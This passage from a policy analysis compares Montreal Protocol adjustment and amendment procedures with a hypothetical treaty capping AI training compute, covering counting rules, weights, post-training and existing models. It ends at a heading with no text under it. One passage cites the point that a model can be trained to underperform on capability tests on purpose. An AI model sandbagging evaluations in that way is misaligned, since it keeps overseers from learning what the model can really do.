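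In November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new. The Ozone Secretariat called this adequate, but the parties' own expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026). Donors had complained that the panel based its estimates on the most that countries were allowed to consume, not on what they actually consume, and the $335 million left over from earlier years suggests the donors were at least partly right. Still, the agreed sum is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, and it has to cover both the end of HCFCs and the cuts in HFCs. A developing country asked to accept another acceleration might reasonably want a firmer promise than the one made in 2007.

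### Where adjustments stalled, and where they loosened the rules

Methyl bromide is the difficult case, because farmers use it to fumigate soil and stored crops and no single replacement works for every crop and pest. The parties agreed in 1997 that developed countries would stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. They fought so hard over the exceptions that in 2004 they had to call an extraordinary meeting, the first in the Protocol's history. There they allowed new production in 2005 of up to 30 per cent of the 1991 level.

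In December 2005 the European Community proposed an adjustment to the developing countries' methyl bromide schedule. The parties postponed the proposal and never adopted it, so the developing countries' deadline stayed at 2015. At the same meeting the United States was asking for multi-year exemptions, which probably made it harder to ask poorer countries for more. Developed countries kept their exemptions for some years after the phase-out date, although the amounts fell. In 2007 the parties approved about 4,400 tonnes for 2009, down from 7,500 for 2008. Up to 3,962 tonnes of the 2009 amount were for the United States.

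The 2018 adjustment, by contrast, eased the rules. The 2007 schedule had reserved the small HCFC allowance after the phase-out for servicing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. In Quito the parties extended its permitted uses, for both developed and developing countries, to servicing existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and sprays for treating burns. The total quantities stayed at 0.5 per cent for developed countries and an average of 2.5 per cent for developing ones, so the damage to the ozone layer could hardly increase much. But the adjustment legalized some uses that would have been illegal from 2020, which shows that the parties can use adjustments to relax obligations as well as tighten them.

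The parties seem to have tightened limits when three conditions held: substitutes existed, the main producers could make money from them, and someone paid the countries that couldn't afford the switch. CFCs met the first two conditions in developed countries by 1992, and the Fund supplied the third in developing ones. HCFCs came close to meeting all three in 2007. The expert panel on technology recommended an earlier phase-out, and the European Community argued that alternatives existed for most uses. At Kuwait's request, the parties ordered a study of uses where this was less clear, such as air conditioning in very hot countries. Substitutes for methyl bromide were patchy, and progress was slow even though the legal procedure was the same.

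This explanation is worrying for anyone who hopes to use the same procedure for compute thresholds. A factory that switches from CFCs to a substitute complies with the limit and also stops damaging the ozone layer. Algorithmic progress is the closest thing to a substitute for training compute, and it lets a developer stay under a lower threshold and still build an equally capable model. If the capability is what makes the model dangerous, the substitute defeats the purpose of the limit. A compute threshold that developers find easy to accept may therefore be one that no longer reduces risk much. The ozone record doesn't show how readily states would agree to a limit that imposed a serious burden.

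### Has any adjustment ever gone to a vote?

The parties have almost certainly never voted on an adjustment. In July 2026, during a dispute over a committee seat, the Protocol's executive secretary, Megumi Seki, said she hoped the parties would not have to resort to a vote. It would have been the first under the Montreal Protocol, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Sentient Media, a news outlet, wrote that the parties didn't vote on anything until 2016, which implies that they voted then, but they adopted that year's main decision, the Kigali Amendment, by consensus. On either account, the parties did not vote on the six rounds of adjustments up to 2007, and for 2018 Seki seems the better authority.

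One of two possible readings is that the voting rule worked without anyone having to use it. A government that knows it can be outvoted has little to gain from holding out, so it bargains for the best terms it can get and then joins the consensus. This could describe China's position in 2007. If all 160 parties at the meeting had voted, China would have needed either 53 others to deny the adjustment a two-thirds majority or half of the developing countries voting. Some developing countries were themselves proposing an earlier phase-out, so China may have doubted that it could find enough votes.

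Members of the UN climate talks have never agreed on a voting rule, as Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations* explains, so they cannot take a majority vote when consensus fails. They have also found it much harder to agree on binding cuts than the parties to the ozone treaty have. But climate policy affects nearly every part of the economy, while the ozone treaty began with a few chemicals and a small number of companies. That difference in scope alone could explain most of the extra difficulty.

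On the other reading, the adjustments came from consensus and the voting rule hardly mattered. The deals themselves are some evidence for this. In 2007 the other parties gave China a later baseline and a promise of money, which is a lot to give a country they could outvote. They probably did so because China made more HCFCs than anyone else, and a schedule that it resented and ignored would have achieved little. In 1990 the European Community wanted faster cuts in CFCs and settled for less, and in 2005 nobody forced a vote on the methyl bromide proposal.

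The dispute over a committee seat shows how strong the parties' habit of avoiding votes is. In November 2025, Czechia nominated itself for the Implementation Committee, which handles cases of non-compliance. Twenty-four governments supported Czechia, but Russia objected, backed by Kyrgyzstan. The parties could have voted, but they stayed past midnight and agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting the following July. That meeting started late while delegates looked for a compromise, and the parties then gave the seat to Azerbaijan by acclamation. The prospect of a vote that day may well have helped them agree. Still, these governments waited eight months to avoid voting on a single committee seat, and it's hard to imagine them voting more readily on something that would cost a major economy billions of dollars.

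Both readings are probably right about different countries. The voting rule lets the parties overrule a small state that holds out alone, and may discourage it from trying. There is much less reason to think that the rule sways a state whose cooperation the treaty depends on. Governments have repeatedly accepted changes to binding limits without ratifying each one, over nearly three decades. No one yet knows whether a large producer would obey a limit it had voted against or leave the Protocol instead. For compute thresholds, that is the more important question, because so few countries have the chips and companies to train the largest models.

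### HFCs, 2025 and 2026

HFCs, which the parties added through the Kigali Amendment, are now the obvious candidates for another acceleration. Most of their schedule lies ahead, with the final cuts due between 2036 and 2047. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. Tightening a limit should cost countries little when they are already below it.

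So far, the parties have only asked what faster HFC cuts might cost. UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) records that in November 2025 they asked the expert panel for funding scenarios, separate from its main estimate, in which some developing countries voluntarily cut HFCs ahead of the targets. One delegation also wanted scenarios for countries that skip HFCs and move straight to alternatives the Protocol does not control, but the others dropped the idea after a long debate.

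Outside the negotiations, Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) called on governments to start thinking about how to strengthen the HFC schedule and fund it better, in *10 Years After Kigali*, published in October by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. On 9 November, two days after the parties' annual meeting ended, ministers met in Kigali with representatives of industry, charities and campaign groups and promised to speed up implementation of the amendment (RNA News, *Global partners push to accelerate Kigali Amendment implementation to limit warming*, 2026). That means meeting the existing limits sooner, which any country may do on its own and which does not change what the treaty requires.

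A proposal to bring the HFC limits forward would have had to reach the parties by early May 2026 for a decision that November, and the working group's list of issues in July included none. The timing is difficult because one group of developing countries has had a limit on HFCs only since 2024, and the other will not have one until 2028. Several of these countries were already arguing that the Fund was too small for their existing obligations.

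The parties also passed up a chance to tighten the HCFC schedule. The 2007 decision called for a 2025 review of developing countries' 2.5 per cent servicing allowance. Delegates discussed the allowance that July, agreed to leave it unchanged and concluded that this required no formal decision.

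## Why new substances needed amendments, and what Kigali shows

The parties can add a new chemical to the Protocol only by an amendment, which each state is free to ratify or not. This matters because companies that have to give up one chemical usually switch to another, which may not be listed in any annex.

### How the parties add a substance

Under Article 2(10), in UNEP's current text, the parties must follow Article 9 of the 1985 Vienna Convention to add substances to an annex, remove them, or decide which controls apply to them.

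Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9*, any party may propose an amendment, and the Secretariat must circulate the text at least six months before the meeting. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt an amendment to a protocol (the Convention itself needs three-quarters). Each government then decides whether to ratify. The amendment enters into force 90 days after two-thirds of the protocol's parties have ratified it, unless the protocol provides otherwise, and it binds only parties that have ratified it. For a state that ratifies later, it takes effect 90 days after that state does so.

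An amendment is easier to pass at the meeting than an adjustment, but harder to bring into force afterwards. Both need six months' notice and a two-thirds vote, and an adjustment also needs a majority in each group of countries.

The parties have reduced that difficulty by requiring far fewer ratifications, usually twenty. With that threshold, the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs, entered into force on 1 January 2019. The default rule would have required ratification by two-thirds of the 198 parties, or 132. The 132nd ratification came in May 2022, so the amendment would have entered into force that August.

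The Convention also contains a faster, opt-out procedure that the parties do not use for new chemicals. Under Article 10, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2019), a change to an annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected. The lists of chemicals are in annexes, but a protocol's own rule for its annexes takes precedence over Article 10, and the Montreal Protocol has such a rule in Article 2(10). Article 10 also prevents any annex change that involves amending a protocol from taking effect until the amendment is in force. New chemicals have generally come with new treaty articles setting their limits, so the opt-out procedure would have saved little time.

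### The clause that disappeared in 1990

In the 1987 text, also from UNEP, Article 2(10)(b) provided that decisions on new substances "shall become effective" if two-thirds of the parties present and voting accepted them. It's not obvious what this added.

The Montreal Protocol may have meant that a vote was enough to add a new chemical. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention lets a protocol set its own conditions for an amendment to enter into force, and a two-thirds vote without ratification could have been such a condition. The parties could then have added a chemical about as easily as they changed the limits on an existing one.

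Or the clause may have repeated the majority needed to adopt an amendment, which states would still have to ratify. This reading makes the clause redundant, but it fits the rest of the text better. Unlike Article 2(9), the clause didn't say that the decisions would bind all parties. The 1987 rules also gave the largest consumers a veto over a change in a number. It would have been strange to give them no veto over the addition of a whole new chemical, unless ratification was supposed to protect them. In London in 1990, with the clause still in force, the parties added more CFCs and two solvents by an amendment that states had to ratify.

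The London Amendment deleted Article 2(10)(b), which seemed to let a plain two-thirds vote add new chemicals. UNEP's text of the amendment includes no reason for the deletion. The parties may only have been removing a confusing sentence, but the clause would also have undercut the protection they were giving developing countries through a separate group majority on adjustments.

At the same meeting, the parties also recommended a review of Article 9 to speed up amendments (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision II/16*). The next year they asked a group of legal experts to look at faster procedures (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision III/17*). In November 1993 the Convention's parties considered the experts' conclusions and agreed that there was "no need to expedite" the procedure (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision III/3*). By then the London Amendment had entered into force, helped by its low threshold, which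 may have made reform seem less urgent.

The same 1993 meeting shows the drawback the parties had accepted in requiring ratification for amendments. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/1*, they simply noted the adjustments adopted in Copenhagen a year earlier, which had already taken effect, but they had to urge governments to speed up ratification of the Copenhagen amendment.

### Why HFCs were outside the treaty

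HFCs contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, so the early negotiators had no reason to list them. They became a problem largely because many companies switched to them as the Protocol phased out CFCs and then HCFCs. Demand for cooling was also growing. By 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat, HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, fast enough to double every five to seven years. Some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Without new controls, annual HFC emissions were expected to almost triple between 2020 and 2050.

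Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Protocol in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own proposal that year. China, India and Brazil were among the main opponents. They argued that HFCs were a climate problem and belonged in the climate treaties, where the Kyoto Protocol already covered them. This position also benefited them, because Kyoto set binding targets only for developed countries, while the ozone treaty would eventually limit every country.

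Both sides could find support in the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention helped the supporters by counting changes in climate among the "adverse effects" its parties must guard against. But that duty concerns activities that modify the ozone layer, and the case against HFCs was never mainly about ozone. Article 2(10) of the Montreal Protocol, however, lets the parties add "any substances", without requiring that they deplete ozone.

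The practical argument for using the ozone treaty to control HFCs was better than the legal one. HFCs leak over many years from millions of refrigerators and air conditioners, so a government would struggle to measure and limit the emissions. The Protocol avoids that problem by limiting production and consumption. Substitutes for HFCs also existed for many uses.

The opposition weakened gradually. President Obama and President Xi agreed in June 2013 to work together on reducing HFCs, and India submitted its own proposal in 2015. By September 2016, 41 parties had submitted four rival drafts. These came from the three North American countries, India, the EU and its members, and a group of eight island states. The Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) sets the drafts side by side.

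By this stage the argument was mostly about dates, baselines and money. India's draft defined the "full conversion costs" of a factory to include patents and the profit lost when it closed. The final amendment has no such definition, though it does extend the Multilateral Fund to HFCs. The EU had wanted a separate legal category for HFCs, outside the definition of controlled substances, but gave this up in July 2016. It had also proposed adding climate to the Protocol's preamble. The parties left the preamble alone and in effect settled the dispute about the right forum by adding a provision that HFCs would also stay within the climate treaties.

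The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on the morning of 15 October 2016, after negotiating all night. The text, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), sets four schedules. The percentages below are shares of a baseline that combines past HFC use with an allowance for HCFCs.

| Countries | First limit | Later steps | Final limit |
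|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 90% from 2019 | 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 95% from 2020 | 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 100% from 2024 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies | 100% from 2028 | 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 | 15% from 2047 |

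The easier terms did not always lead to quick ratification. Of the fifteen countries in the second and fourth rows, five (Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Iran, Iraq and Qatar) had still not ratified in November 2026. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan ratified only in September and October 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

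### How long it took, compared with an adjustment

The 2007 adjustment, which brought forward the HCFC phase-out, is a useful comparison with Kigali because it also required developing countries to give up chemicals they were using more of every year.

| | 2007 HCFC adjustment | Kigali Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First formal proposals | By mid-March 2007 | 2009 |
| Adopted | September 2007 | October 2016 |
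| In force | 14 May 2008 | 1 January 2019 |
| Bound on that date | Every party that had accepted limits on HCFCs | The 65 parties that had ratified |

The adjustment took about 14 months from proposal to binding force and the amendment nearly ten years, but these figures exaggerate the difference between the two procedures. It took around seven of the ten years to persuade governments to agree, and an adjustment would have needed that agreement too, because the parties avoid votes. The 14 months also exclude the several years governments spent discussing an earlier end to HCFCs before anyone formally proposed it.

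The time from adoption to entry into force is a fairer measure. The adjustment took less than eight months. Kigali took more than two years and did not initially bind China, India or the United States. The next table gives the dates for the main HFC-producing economies.

| Party | Ratified | Time since adoption | Bound from |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 September 2018 | 1 year 11 months | 1 January 2019 |
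| Japan | 18 December 2018 | 2 years 2 months | 1 January 2019 |
| China | 17 June 2021 | 4 years 8 months | 15 September 2021 |
| India | 27 September 2021 | 4 years 11 months | 26 December 2021 |
| United States | 31 October 2022 | 6 years | 29 January 2023 |

These delays probably did little harm to the climate. China's first limit took effect in 2024 and India's will take effect in 2028, so both ratified in plenty of time. The United States was the exception. If it had ratified in time, it would have had to keep to 90 per cent of its baseline from 2019. It was not bound until 2023, although cuts under its own law began in 2022.

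So a long ratification period is tolerable if the first limits are years away. The Kigali negotiators could wait because cooling equipment lasts a long time and the damage builds up over decades. They also let states declare that they would apply the controls provisionally before the amendment bound them. This kind of amendment procedure would help much less if a treaty had to stop something dangerous within a year or two, even if amendments needed few ratifications to enter into force.

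### Future votes on HFCs

Kigali also widened the power of adjustment by making HFCs controlled substances, whose limits the parties can change by a vote under Article 2(9). For developing countries, the amendment explicitly makes the schedules "subject to any adjustments" under that article. A state that ratifies Kigali therefore accepts both the current limits and any tighter ones the parties adopt later.

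Kigali also added the power to adjust global warming potentials. This matters because the HFC limits are set in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the gases' potentials differ widely. A hundred tonnes of HFC-134a, with a potential of 1,430, count as 143,000 tonnes, while the same weight of HFC-32 counts as 67,500. Raising the figure for HFC-32 would leave countries that had switched to it since their baseline years with less room under their limits, even if the schedule stayed the same.

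This may be why the North American and Indian drafts would have allowed changes to the global warming potentials only by consensus. The final text has no such restriction, so the ordinary voting rule applies. The parties left the potentials of several HCFCs in the annex blank, and these count as zero until the parties supply a figure by adjustment.

Article 2(9) counts the votes of "the Parties" but does not specify whether this includes a party that has never ratified Kigali. Read literally, it would let that party vote on HFC limits that will not apply to it.

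### The patchwork, and the trade bans that shrink it

Each state chooses which amendments to ratify, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol do not all have the same obligations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives the number of parties to each of the five amendments in July 2026.

| Amendment | In force | Main additions | Parties, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | August 1992 | More CFCs and two solvents | 197 |
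| Copenhagen, 1992 | June 1994 | Limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide | 197 |
| Montreal, 1997 | November 1999 | Licences for trade in controlled substances | 197 |
| Beijing, 1999 | February 2002 | Limits on HCFC production, and one new chemical | 197 |
| Kigali, 2016 | January 2019 | HFCs | 173 |

The first four amendments took a long time to reach near-universal ratification. In 1997, seven years after London and five after Copenhagen, the parties noted that many of them had yet to ratify either amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/10*. In 2013 five parties had still not ratified all four. Kigali is also taking time. It had 169 parties on 7 November 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025), and 176 by 18 November 2026, according to allAfrica. That leaves out 22 of the Protocol's 198 parties, including Ukraine, Algeria, Kazakhstan and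 several small island states.

The negotiators limited this patchwork of obligations partly by requiring states to ratify amendments in order. A state may ratify the Kigali Amendment only if it has already ratified the Beijing Amendment or does so at the same time. This stops governments from accepting the newest obligations while skipping older ones.

The other was to restrict trade. Article 4 of the Protocol requires parties to ban trade in controlled substances with states outside the treaty. In 1990 the parties added a paragraph that makes a state a non-party under Article 4 for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, even if it has been in the Protocol since 1987. Such a state can avoid the ban only if it has reported data showing that it fully complies with the controls anyway, and a meeting of the parties decides that it does.

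These bans give governments a reason to ratify that has nothing to do with the ozone layer. A country without chemical factories risks losing its supply of refrigerants, and a country that exports them risks losing its customers. The threat is much weaker against a country that makes its own chemicals and sells them mostly at home. It's hard to separate the effect of the bans from that of the Multilateral Fund, but the Ozone Secretariat itself cited the bans in 2013, when it urged the last five parties to ratify so that they could avoid trade sanctions.

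Listing a chemical does not automatically trigger the bans. In 1992 the parties agreed to limit methyl bromide, but they only added a ban on importing it from non-parties five years later, through the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997). For HFCs, the bans start on 1 January 2033, provided at least seventy parties have ratified Kigali. Enough had done so by the spring of 2019, so the remaining 22 know when they need to join by. Until then they can buy and sell HFCs as before.

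### Should new substances need ratification?

The case for requiring an amendment is that states had agreed only to limits on substances they knew about. A legislature that approved the Protocol in 1988 could check which of its industries used the listed CFCs and halons, then decide whether to let other governments change the limits. It could not have done this for HFCs, which hardly anyone used at the time and which raised a different environmental problem. If a two-thirds majority had been able to impose HFC limits in 2009, India and China would have had to cut chemicals they had never agreed to discuss, under a treaty they thought was the wrong one for the issue. They might well have refused to comply or left the treaty.

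The need for ratification also gave reluctant governments more bargaining power, which may have improved the result. They got later deadlines, more generous baselines and money, and nearly all of them eventually joined. Requiring ratification for new substances probably also makes the adjustment power easier to accept, because governments are more comfortable giving up control of the dates if they can still decide which substances are covered.

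But substitutes can escape control for years. While the parties argued, HFC use grew rapidly, partly because the Protocol limited other chemicals. The same had already happened with HCFCs on a smaller scale. In 1990 the parties put them in an annex as "transitional substances" and required reports on them, but set no limits until the Copenhagen Amendment. A treaty that can tighten old limits quickly but add new ones only slowly tends to push companies toward whatever it hasn't listed yet.

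Whether the treaty already covers a substance is also a poor guide to how much a decision about it matters. The 2007 adjustment affected whole industries without any government having to ratify it. Annex F lists only 18 HFCs, and the parties would need another amendment and another round of ratifications to control a nineteenth, even one that very few companies used.

Negotiators can reduce this problem by listing a broad family of things at the start, so that later variants are already covered. This would matter a great deal in a compute treaty, because developers could change their training methods much faster than a chemical company can build a new factory. But a broader definition also requires states to accept votes on things that do not exist yet, and the more it covers, the weaker the claim that they knew what they were agreeing to.

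## Deciding which parts of a compute limit a vote may change

A hypothetical treaty with sixty parties bans training any AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It has an adjustment clause modelled on Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, and its drafters must decide which changes the clause covers and which need an amendment.

The parties might want to change the numerical limit or the rules for counting operations, which determine whether a given model is over it. They might also want to limit things the treaty doesn't mention, such as the compute a company uses to run a finished model, the size of chip clusters, or what a model can do in tests.

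### Adjustments and new substances

Letting a vote change the number is easy to justify. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is like lowering a CFC limit from 50 to 15 per cent. The states that ratified the treaty knew what it limited and that the amount could change.

Counting rules are harder. They look like technical details, but they can matter more than the number. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours of training and the share of that speed they actually reached. The other uses the size of the model and its training data:

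training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers (counting only those active at each step), and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A run that comes to 0.8 × 10²⁵ by one method and 1.12 × 10²⁵ by the other is legal only by the first method. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean, about 0.95 × 10²⁵, which makes this run legal.

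Which operations count can make a far bigger difference. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves were useful only to that model at that stage of its training. By the same test, they would exclude compute used to generate reusable training data with another model, but they acknowledge that a recital of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

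A reasonable rule would let a vote change how the parties measure or weight operations the treaty already covers, but not add a kind of operation the treaty left out. The table applies this rule to the likely candidates.

| Possible revision | Closest ozone parallel | Vote or amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A new threshold | A new limit on a listed substance | Vote |
| A new weight or measuring method for operations already covered | A new ozone-depleting potential | Vote, with limits on its effect |
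| Counting operations outside the definition of training | A new substance | Amendment |
| A limit on compute used to run models | A new substance | Amendment |
| A first limit on the size of chip clusters | A new substance | Amendment |
| A limit on measured capabilities | A new substance, and a new kind of control | Amendment |

Chip clusters are a borderline case, because a limit on total compute is hard to enforce without some control over clusters. If the original treaty already limits cluster size, the parties should be able to adjust that limit by majority vote, along with the compute threshold.

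Some drafts would allow much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty whose technical body could propose changes to compute thresholds, cluster sizes, technical definitions and the boundaries of banned research. The United States and China, the only initial members of the council above that body, could each veto any change. Most other states would have no veto, so they have more reason to want a clause that narrowly limits what can be changed.

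### How a narrow definition would repeat the HFC problem

If the drafters limit only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, they may leave out a substantial share of the compute used to train it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the later stages, to improve its reasoning. A limit on pretraining alone would have seemed adequate not long ago. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, one of the main later stages, took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. They say they probably wouldn't have predicted DeepSeek's figure a year earlier.

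Under the narrow definition, a company could legally pretrain a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then use 5 × 10²⁵ on post-training, for a total of nearly six times the limit. The parties could prohibit this only by amendment, and the states where such companies are based would have the least reason to ratify it.

HFCs went uncontrolled in much the same way. They did not deplete the ozone layer, though, whereas extra post-training can produce the capabilities that the ban is meant to prevent.

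A broad definition of training avoids most of this problem. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Erben and colleagues suggest counting everything that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters unless a rule specifically exempts it. Parties that start with such a definition can vote to discount harmless kinds of computation, and they don't have to wait for ratifications before the limit covers a dangerous kind.

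Even this would not cover the compute used to run a model after training, and some models give better answers when they use more compute on each question. Erben and colleagues leave it out because whoever uses the model usually chooses the amount. That makes sense for a law aimed at developers but leaves a gap in a ban. A limit on total running compute would restrict popular chatbots first, even harmless ones, so the parties would need a different unit, perhaps compute per task.

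The drafters could prepare for that by requiring, from the start, reports on the compute used to run models, without limiting it. The ozone parties did this with HCFCs in 1990. They later left the developing countries' HCFC schedule blank and filled it in by adjustment, which is a precedent for setting a first limit by vote. But those states knew which chemicals the schedule would cover. A blank limit on running models would give the other parties power over the daily business of almost every AI company, and few legislatures would approve it.

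### Why a new weight matters more for compute

The closest technical parallel to a compute counting rule is the ozone-depleting potential, the adjustable weight on each tonne of a substance. In 1995 the parties lowered methyl bromide's weight from 0.7 to 0.6 in the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. A compute treaty could similarly weight operations by numerical precision (the number of bits the chip uses to store each number) or by stage of training.

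The methyl bromide change did not affect how much of the pesticide a country could use, because each country's limit was a percentage of its own 1991 level and the new weight applied to both its 1991 use and its later use. We can compare a country that used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 with a developer that trains a model using 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations on 8-bit numbers.

| | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
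| **Methyl bromide** | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Baseline, weighted tonnes | 700 | 600 |
| Limit at 75% of baseline, weighted tonnes | 525 | 450 |
| Actual tonnes allowed | 750 | 750 |
| **8-bit operations** | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted total for the run | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Limit | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Actual operations allowed | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

The compute threshold is an absolute number, so it doesn't adjust to offset a change in how operations are weighted. Doubling the weight of 8-bit operations effectively halves the threshold for everyone who uses them, and in this case makes a legal training run illegal.

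A new weight can sometimes change how strict the ozone treaty's limits are, too. Methyl bromide is the only substance in its annex, but where several gases share a limit, a new weight changes how much of the limit each one uses. The treaty also sets a few limits using absolute numbers. In 1997, for instance, the parties based developing countries' production limits for the main CFCs and halons on the lower of their recent average and 0.3 weighted kilograms per person. A new weight would change how many actual tonnes that per-person figure allowed. With a compute limit, any new weight changes how much actual computing is allowed.

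There is a good case for not weighting by precision at all. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all formats equally, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well whatever the format. A discount for 8-bit operations would reward a cheaper way of reaching the same capability. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers gain nothing by using lower precision. (For chip clusters they use a different measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits.)

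A vote to change how compute is counted could raise the limit for some models almost fortyfold without changing the threshold number. BitNet, for example, is a method that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, and Erben and colleagues calculate that the 6 in the formula above could fall to 0.16 for such models. With the usual 6, a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to just over 10²⁵ FLOP and is banned. With 0.16, it comes to about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the limit. The lower figure is based on how much energy the operations use, which is a poor guide to what the model can do.

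The case for weighting by stage is stronger, since post-training sometimes adds a lot of capability for little compute. If post-training operations counted three times, a run with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁴ of post-training would go from 9 × 10²⁴, which is legal, to 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. But no single weight would suit every technique. The research institute AllenAI used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers, while the original training had taken 4 × 10²⁵. Even a weight of a thousand on the later training would add only about 1 per cent to the original figure.

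The drafters should probably start with every weight at one. They should also treat any later change of weight as a change to the threshold, subject to the same size limits.

### Is training compute worth limiting?

Some critics think compute is too poor a measure for its thresholds to be worth adjusting. Erben and colleagues reply to one of them, the computer scientist Sara Hooker. She argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, that small models often beat larger ones, and that nobody had scientifically justified a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

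As evidence, Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent with only about 2 per cent more compute. Small models still seem less flexible across subjects, and compute predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well. But it is much worse at predicting performance on any single task, which is a serious weakness if the main fear is one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

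Erben and colleagues answer that the EU can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and that the threshold works best for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. These answers are good for the EU but weaker for the sixty-party treaty, which has no way to designate models below the threshold and bans those above it. A harmless model above the EU's threshold means some extra paperwork and testing for its developer, but under the treaty nobody could build it.

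The best defence of a compute ban is that the alternatives come too late. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argue that developers can learn what a model is capable of only after training it, when it may be impossible to contain. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the score on a capability test, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose. The institute also expects compute to track capability better under its own draft, which, unlike the sixty-party treaty, restricts research into better algorithms.

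Adjusting the threshold can therefore fix only part of the problem. If the compute needed for a given capability halves across the industry, the parties can halve the threshold. But if one company finds a trick that the others don't know, no single threshold is right for everyone, because one low enough to stop that company would ban many harmless models elsewhere.

### What happens to models that already exist

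When the parties to the Montreal Protocol lower a limit, they restrict what companies may make and sell from then on, and people can keep the refrigerators they already own. Lowering a compute threshold is harder because it puts models that people already use over the limit. If the sixty parties cut the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) would both exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ in mid-2025. Many of these are open models, which anyone can download and copy, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable.

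Scher and colleagues would let people keep using such models but limit further training to 10²³ FLOP. This resembles the HCFC allowance for servicing old equipment, which the parties restricted in 1995 to equipment "existing at that date". Unlike refrigerators, which eventually wear out, models can be copied forever, so the exempt stock never has to shrink.

The cap on further training is stricter than it might look. A company could not repeat the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B under the cap, since that took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP by Erben and colleagues' estimate, though it could repeat the Tülu exercise two hundred times within it. The draft bans any post-training *run* above the limit, so it is somewhat unclear whether several smaller runs count together. They should, because otherwise a company could avoid the limit by stopping a run and starting another.

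The clause also needs a cut-off date. If every model finished before the new limit takes effect is exempt, companies will rush to train large ones. The largest runs typically take two to six months, so a company could fit in two or more during the year or longer that an ozone adjustment takes. Moving the cut-off back to the day the secretariat circulates the proposal would prevent the rush, but it would also let any single party cast doubt on everyone's training plans by proposing a very low number each year. The day of adoption is a better choice because everyone knows the result by then, and a company that starts a larger run afterwards does so at its own risk.

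### Up, down and by how much

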